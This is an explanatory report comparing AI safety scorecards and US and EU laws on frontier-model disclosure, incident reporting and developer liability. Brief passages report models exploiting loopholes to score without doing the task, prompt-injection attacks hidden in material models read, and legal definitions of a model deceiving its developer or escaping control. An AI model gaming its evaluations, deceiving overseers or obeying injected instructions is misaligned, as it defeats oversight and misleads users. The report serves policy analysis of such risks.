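The 65 criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that treats it partially gets 25%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria within a group have different weights,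 which the researchers set according to their own view of what matters.

Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance, so its overall score is:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%

This was the highest score. OpenAI scored 33%, followed by the Abu Dhabi company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. No company described a proper process for finding kinds of risk it had not already thought of, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

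These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and say that AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices than the nuclear industry. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion, which suggests that most developers could do much better without inventing anything new.

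The researchers do not seem to have measured how often independent raters agree. One researcher made the first scores for three of the four groups, and another made those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team continued until disagreements were "minimal". Because the reviewers could see the first scores, this process cannot produce an agreement rate like the transparency index's. But the team published its reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. G42's score, which came third, especially deserves a check because SaferAI helped to write the company's framework, as the study discloses.

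A larger weakness of the method is that a company may not do what its framework promises. xAI committed to sharing the results of its tests, but then released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also reward a company for having a process even if the process is bad, so a developer could earn a good score for defining a danger threshold that is far too high.

### The same companies on each scorecard

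Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index. The table below lists them in order of transparency score. It includes the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published the same month as the transparency index.

| Company | Transparency index, Dec 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, Dec 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | SaferAI framework score |
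|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 | 2.66 | B+ | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.08 | 2.01 | B- | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 | 2.28 | B- | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- | No framework |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | 21% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | No framework |
| Mistral | 18 | Not graded | 0.33 | D- | No framework |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two rankings are more similar than their top places suggest. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs lead the transparency index, but the Future of Life Institute does not grade them. Among the eight companies that appear in both indices, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in each. The rank correlation between the transparency scores and the July 2026 safety scores is 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, though this figure is rough because it covers only eight companies.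 The correlation with the information-sharing grades alone is 0.75, so the safety domain that seems closest to transparency matches the transparency index no better than the overall safety scores do.

DeepSeek's rank differs most between the current editions, ranking fourth of the eight developers for transparency and seventh for safety. It releases its model weights but has published no safety framework, and the panel found little or nothing to assess in its risk testing.

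SaferAI's scores help show how much the choice of judges matters, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings and draws on its evidence for the safety-frameworks domain, but has its own panel assign the grades. Both sets of judges put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five companies in the table that have a framework. They differ only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because it made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind often left itself room to decide later. The institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

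Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so the two groups read different versions. SaferAI has also since updated its ratings. Even so, different judges assessing the same subject rank developers in nearly the same order. The bigger differences between scorecards probably come from their choice of topics.

### Why xAI came last on one scorecard and fourth on another

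In December 2025, xAI tied for last among the 13 companies in the transparency index but came fourth of eight in the AI Safety Index. The two indices used evidence from slightly different periods. The transparency index covers models that were flagships in May 2025, and xAI published the final version of its safety framework that August. But that one document could have affected only a few of the 100 transparency indicators.

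The choice of topics explains much more of the difference in rankings. xAI had disclosed very little about how it built its models, which counted heavily in the transparency index but hardly at all in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's panel gave xAI a C for information sharing, its best grade. The company had signed part of the EU Code, joined the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey, all of which are indicators in that domain. Its safety framework also helped. SaferAI's researchers considered it weak, especially on what xAI would do about the dangers it describes, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had no framework.

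xAI's fourth place was also less impressive than it sounds, because it scored 1.17 and Alibaba, in eighth and last place, scored 0.98. The panel had already failed xAI on current harms and existential safety.

By July 2026 xAI had fallen to seventh of nine, with a score of 0.65. Its letter grades fell by a total of 2.6 points across the six domains, and 2 of those points came from governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D). The reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale, but its grade for current harms was already an F and could not fall further.

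A likely reason for xAI's fall is that it did not answer the 2026 survey, though it had answered earlier ones. Taking part is an indicator under information sharing, and the survey is an important source of evidence on whistleblowing, which makes up most of the governance domain. At least some of the fall is therefore probably due to xAI telling the institute less, rather than to any change in how it builds or releases its models. The panel also gained a new member between the editions, so a difference in judgement may have contributed.

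### What expert grading gains and loses

Experts can consider practices that a disclosure checklist would ignore or even reward. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it revealed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Disclosing this could only help OpenAI's score on a checklist, but the institute's reviewers treated the timing as a safety gap. The report recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use begins.

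Experts can also compare a company's policy with its record. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising Meta. The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports, so a newspaper investigation can lower a company's grade.

Admitting to a bad practice can hurt a company's grade, because it gives the reviewers something to criticise. Silence usually earns a poor grade too, but not always. When the reviewers assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

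The grades are also much harder to reproduce than a checklist score. The institute publishes its evidence and a summary of the reviewers' comments but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the company was mediocre or that half gave it an A and half an F. They also cannot tell how heavily each reviewer weighed, for example, benchmark results against lawsuits.

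Small differences in opinion between reviewers can change a published grade. If five reviewers grade each domain and one of them lowers a company from B to B- in one domain, the domain average falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such changes would have lowered OpenAI from a C+ to a C. If a law tied legal protection to grades like these, a developer could hardly know in advance what it had to do to qualify.

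The choice of graders may also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned publicly about losing control of AI, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early supporter of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but xAI's F does not suggest favouritism.

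The panel's worries about superintelligence probably matter most in the existential-safety domain. Without that domain, Anthropic's average, based on the letter grades in the table, rises from 2.55 to 2.80 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.26, but the order of the eight shared companies stays the same. The worries therefore lower the grades without changing the ranking, though this test cannot show whether they also influenced the other five domains.

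### The institute's caveats and the companies' replies

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It relies mostly on public information, so it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. Some important matters, such as safety culture and spending on protecting model weights, are largely invisible from outside. The institute also thinks that its current-harms domain understates real harm, because benchmarks do not capture problems such as users' self-harm.

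Chinese and Western companies are also hard to compare. American developers often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers may put more effort into meeting official rules and standards, including drafts that are not yet in force. The institute explained Chinese regulation to its reviewers to reduce bias from this difference. But in its final report it recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek move beyond "passive deference to regulation", so a company that mainly follows its government's rules can still expect a low grade.

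Mistral is the only company to have made a specific objection. It told Axios that the approach penalises developers of open models, because businesses that download a model can add whatever safeguards they need. This is partly fair for the indicator on whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, since a developer loses control over a model once anyone can download it. But it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework or why it got an F for governance. Alibaba also releases open models and scored more than twice as high, and the flagship that Wan and colleagues assessed for the transparency index in 2025 was one of Mistral's closed models.

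Replies to the December 2025 edition were vaguer. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advance, and xAI sent an apparently automated message reading "Legacy media lies", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. OpenAI said it tests its models rigorously and shares its safety frameworks and research, according to The American Bazaar. None of the three companies disputed a particular grade in these replies.

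### Testing the models directly

A newer kind of scorecard tests how models behave instead of relying on disclosure or expert opinion. In early December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, as described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another measures how easily attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.3% of cases.

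Google therefore has a very poor result on one test and the best on another, although for different models. A company's place on such a scorecard depends heavily on which model and which danger the testers choose. The results do not depend on what the company has published, and other researchers could in principle repeat the tests, which is not true of the panel's grades. But a behavioural test cannot show whether a developer has a plan for a dangerous model or would delay releasing one.

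## What must frontier developers disclose by law, and what protection do those laws give them?

Several laws now penalise developers that withhold required information, whereas taking part in a scorecard is voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, California also has a law on training data, and the European Union's AI Act covers both subjects. Most of these laws let developers keep trade secrets and report some matters to the government in confidence. None of them protects a developer from a lawsuit by someone its model has injured.

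### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois later copied most of its wording. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

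Few companies meet both tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, although analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. IBM reports that training its Granite 3.0 8B model used less than 1% of the threshold. A start-up that spent billions on training before it had many customers would also avoid the heavier duties. Crowell & Moring reads these state laws as applying to developers anywhere in the world if people in the state can use their models.

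The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that harms its users in separate incidents, even if the total harm exceeds these thresholds.

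A large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but the developer has to follow what it has published. A company that broke such a promise used to risk only its reputation, but in California it can now be fined. The developer can still weaken its framework, provided that within 30 days it publishes the new version and a justification, which nobody has to approve.

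Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

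Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

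The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose most capable model was stolen might have nothing to report until the theft led to someone being hurt or killed. One kind of incident doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

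SB 53 protects developers in several ways:

- Confidentiality: incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.
- Redaction: a developer can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.
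- Good faith: the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.
- A federal route: the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least about as strict as California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow that standard, and does so, has met California's reporting duty. If it breaches the federal standard, it breaches California law too.

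The redaction rule relies heavily on trust, because the developer decides what is a trade secret and does not have to send the state the unredacted version. Under the good-faith exception, a sincere statement is still a violation if no reasonable company would have made it.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The state could not use the clause to fine a smaller frontier developer that broke the law by publishing nothing.

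SB 53 gives the public no general right to sue over violations, but employees who work on catastrophic risks can sue if their company punishes them for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

SB 53 also does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the victims' families could still sue the developer for negligence. Even if the developer had met every duty in SB 53, the statute would give it no defence, though its lawyers could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

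### New York's RAISE Act

New York originally passed a stricter law than California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment brought the two closer by adopting California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers did not yet have to comply in early December 2026.

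The required framework and model reports are nearly identical to California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

Large developers must also register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. They must identify their offices and major owners, including anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held company, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. An unregistered developer may have to pay $1,000 a day.

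The biggest difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 may be who can change the rules. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under the Act. The Act specifically allows the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information after an incident. New York could therefore require more disclosure without passing another law, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

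New York gives developers the same rights as California to redact documents, and the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Incident reports are confidential, although the office can share them with other government bodies. As in California, developers can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, but they must send New York a copy of each federal report when they file it.

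The RAISE Act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation but, like SB 53, leaves their existing rights unchanged. It also preserves a developer's ability to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. Defendants can usually argue this anyway, so the clause probably adds little.

### Illinois's SB 315

Two Illinois measures have similar names. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* is the safe-harbour bill that stalled in May 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July and offers developers no immunity.

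The Illinois law shares its definitions and core duties with the California and New York laws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same maximum penalties, and a similar registration scheme. Its main innovation is an annual independent audit, which neither other state requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit and the publication of a safety framework, start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

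The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier safety, and the developer must show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking.

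The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state also gets a redacted copy, so officials may be unable to see the passages the developer considers most sensitive.

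SB 315 requires the auditor to check that a developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough. So the auditor would not have to object to a framework that allowed the release of a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The audit still addresses a weakness of the scorecards, which mostly rely on companies' unverified accounts of their own practices.

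In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the whole law, including the audit duty, by following a designated federal standard, whereas in California and New York doing so would satisfy only the incident-reporting rules. To qualify, the federal standard must require independent audits that are at least about as strict as those in Illinois. A clean audit gives the developer no defence against a claim by an injured person. Like New York, Illinois creates no private right to sue over violations and leaves existing rights untouched.

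### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers many more developers than the state laws do. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever it is based and whatever its revenue. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 of the Act gives developers four duties:

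- write technical documentation, covering matters such as the model's architecture, training process, computing power and energy use, and give it to regulators on request
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the material used to train the model.

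In the European Commission's template for the training summary, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, generally the top 10% of those they collected material from. They do not have to list every work. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

The technical documentation contains much of what companies refused to disclose for the transparency index, such as their computing power. But it goes to regulators, not the public, so a developer could comply with this duty without gaining any points on the index.

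The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect it against theft and attack. The information developers disclose under these rules also goes mainly to regulators.

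The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a developer writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and sends both to the Commission's AI Office. The developer publishes summarised versions only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

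Signing the Code is voluntary and has two main benefits. First, a developer that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until official technical standards are available. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Second, Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article sets no fixed reduction, so a developer cannot know in advance how much signing would lower a fine.

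These benefits are much weaker than a safe harbour against lawsuits. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory can still be in breach. Signing also does not give a developer immunity from civil claims. A separate EU directive treats software as a product for strict liability and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The Illinois safe-harbour bill would have given the Code more legal weight. A developer could have met the bill's publication condition partly by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article that provides for the Code.

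Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the whole Code by December 2025. Microsoft, which is not in the index, had also signed it. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It still has to publish a training-data summary, because the Act itself requires one. The other five companies in the index, including Meta, had not signed any of the Code.

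Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

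### The federal proposals

The US federal government has no equivalent law. An executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring note that it left the National Security Agency's director to decide how much training computation would bring a model within the scheme. A draft of the Great American AI Act followed in June 2026, and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, in July.

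The bill would build on the state laws but divide developers differently. Each group in the table below would also have the duties of the groups above it.

| Group | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; confidential summaries of internal risks |
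| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

The spending test would cover a well-funded developer with few customers, which the state laws' revenue test can miss. The FRONTIER Act is also stricter on several points. An official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers would no longer have full control over their own standards. Developers would have to send this official unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions, and report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

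The bill would punish false statements in developers' published reports on new models only if they were made knowingly, and it keeps the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer releasing a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing its report, as long as the Department of Commerce received the report on time.

The independent verification organizations would have a harder job than the Illinois auditors because they would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No one has agreed on how to calculate this, so two competent organizations could reach different answers about the same model. Each verification organization would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the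 organization would then have seven days to decide whether the response was adequate. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted report.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers, but not developers, near-total immunity. Suppose a verifier carelessly approves a developer's safeguards, and someone then uses the model to make a pathogen. The victims' families could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had met its obligations under the Act could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. People who had lost only property could not sue the verifier at all, though they and the families could still sue the developer.

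There is a reasonable case for this immunity, because a verifier might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and face claims for billions after a catastrophe. Without protection, few organizations might take the work. But immunity also removes one reason for verifiers to be careful. The bill relies partly on licensing to give them another, since the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to implement. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems, but revoking a licence would not compensate victims.

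The bill would also preempt, or override, some state law. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state might argue that a duty which already existed when the bill passed is not "new". But the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the drafters meant to displace existing duties too.

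Several kinds of state law would survive. The FRONTIER Act exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. It also exempts laws on protecting children and on the state's own use of AI. California's training-data law would probably also survive, because most of its requirements are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Until Congress acts, developers have to plan for the state laws.

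### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A court could also strike down a disclosure law. xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 items, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Unlike SB 53, the law has no size threshold and no exception for trade secrets.

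xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. It argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. In early March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused.

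The trade-secret argument failed because xAI had been too general. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in its field. xAI had not alleged, for example, that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so a company with more specific evidence might do better. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. The group adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

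The free-speech argument depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. Under "strict scrutiny", which xAI wanted, the government has to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Courts are more lenient with rules about commercial speech. Judge Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives people information that helps them decide whether to use a model. He reasoned that a disclosure can be commercial speech even if it does not propose a sale (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law would probably survive.

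The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so AI Law Wiki slightly overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Although the Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, it filed a brief in favour of transparency in July 2026 (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At that time, CAIDP expected a decision later in the year.

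Lawfare points out that the appeal could affect other AI transparency laws, because the court may settle what level of scrutiny applies. SB 53 could still be vulnerable if California wins, because a safety framework includes a company's opinions about which risks are serious and how to manage them, while whether a dataset contains copyrighted work is mostly a question of fact. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because it found that the reports were not commercial speech.

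A developer could argue that a risk framework is similar. California could reply that customers need to know whether a product is dangerous, and that SB 53 lets each company describe its own approach and doesn't make it take a position on a political controversy. The state's reply seems stronger for test results than for broad statements about risk management. The confidential reports might raise a different question, because customers never see them and so can hardly use them to choose a model.

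### Who sees each disclosure

The table covers laws already passed and gives start dates for duties not yet in force in early December 2026. "Systemic-risk models" are those subject to the stricter EU rules.

| Disclosure | US state laws | EU AI Act | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | Systemic-risk models, for developers that follow the Code | Yes in the US, with redactions; in the EU, at most a summary |
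| Basic facts about a new model | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Yes, for regulators and business customers, with an exemption for some open models | Yes in the US; not necessarily in the EU |
| Results of catastrophic-risk tests | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Systemic-risk models | Summaries in the US; in the EU, at most a summary |
| Training-data summary | California, under AB 2013 | All general-purpose models | Yes |
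| Computing power and energy use | No | Yes, with an exemption for some open models | No |
| Risks from internal use of models | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | No separate report | No |
| Serious safety incidents | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Systemic-risk models | No, apart from yearly anonymised state reports |
| Independent compliance audit | Illinois from 2028 | No yearly audit | Yes, as a summary and a redacted report |

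## Why can disclosure expose a developer to legal risk?

The law still lets frontier developers withhold a good deal of information. An economic argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made in 1981 suggests that developers should need no legal encouragement to publish it. If buyers assume the worst about any firm that stays silent, every firm except the worst gains by publishing the truth about its product.

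Suppose three firms sell products worth 100, 50 and 30. Each firm knows what its own product is worth, while buyers know the three values but not which firm has which. If no firm discloses anything, buyers will pay each one the average, 60. The best firm can get 100 by publishing its test results, so it does. Buyers then know that the other two products are worth 40 on average, so the firm worth 50 publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the last firm's product is worth 30, even if it publishes nothing. Economists call this "unraveling".

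The argument assumes that buyers can trust what firms publish, perhaps because the law punishes lies. It also assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers know each firm has the information, and that they act on what they read. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why sellers often stay silent anyway and whether governments should then require them to disclose.

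### When silence pays

Verrecchia's *Discretionary disclosure* (1983) showed that even a fixed cost of disclosure can stop the unraveling. Suppose it costs each of the three firms 25 to publish. The best firm still publishes, because it keeps 75 instead of the 60 it would get by staying silent. But the firm worth 50 stays silent, because it would keep only 25 if it published and gets 40 if it doesn't. Its silence benefits the worst firm, since buyers now pay 40 for a product worth 30.

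Disclosure might take staff time, help competitors or lead to extra lawsuits. These drawbacks all have the same effect in the example, so outsiders can't tell from a company's silence which one it fears. Unlike the other two, lawsuits probably cost a company more when its test results are worse, because excellent results give a claimant little to use. Fear of lawsuits should therefore discourage disclosure most among developers with mixed or bad results, the ones the public most needs to know about.

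Ronald Dye (1985) pointed out another problem, which is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but each of the three firms has only a 50% chance of having tested its product. If the best firm publishes whenever it has results and the other two never do, the average value of a silent firm is:

(½ × 100 + 50 + 30) ÷ 2½ = 52

The firm worth 50 does slightly better by hiding its results, because buyers think it may not have run the test. When the Future of Life Institute graded AI developers, it found that they are often in this position. Laws such as California's SB 53 make this excuse harder for large developers to use by requiring them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

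Buyers may also have little reason to respond to what a developer discloses or withholds about risk. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails is unlikely to pay less for it because it could help a stranger make a pathogen. The people most at risk may not be customers, in which case they can't penalize a developer's silence by taking their business elsewhere.

### Published tests as proof of knowledge

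A developer that publishes a test showing that its model gives real help with pathogens can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable, and foreseeability is part of any negligence claim. In California, someone suing over a missing warning generally has to prove that the danger was known or knowable when the company sold the product, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm. Proof that a developer knew of a danger and went ahead anyway can also support punitive damages.

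A published test alone would not win the case. The victims' families would still have to show that the attacker used this model, that its help made a difference, and that a reasonable developer would have done more to prevent the attack. The same system card might help the developer rebut the last point if it described sensible safeguards.

Four non-profits have recently tried to use developers' own warnings against them in court. They sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026 to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a long list of the companies' warnings, which the non-profits say are "not wrong".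 The list includes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity.

General warnings like these are weaker evidence than a test of a particular model. They help to show that the companies take the danger seriously, but not that a specific product injured anyone. Private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they are suing over, and a prediction of human extinction does not help to prove such a loss.

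Claimants can also use evidence that a developer never published. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims, in their *First Amended Complaint*. OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages in those conversations as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). The parents also allege that OpenAI launched the product knowing that some of its features would endanger minors without guardrails, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. If they can prove this, OpenAI will gain little protection from having left it out of a system card.

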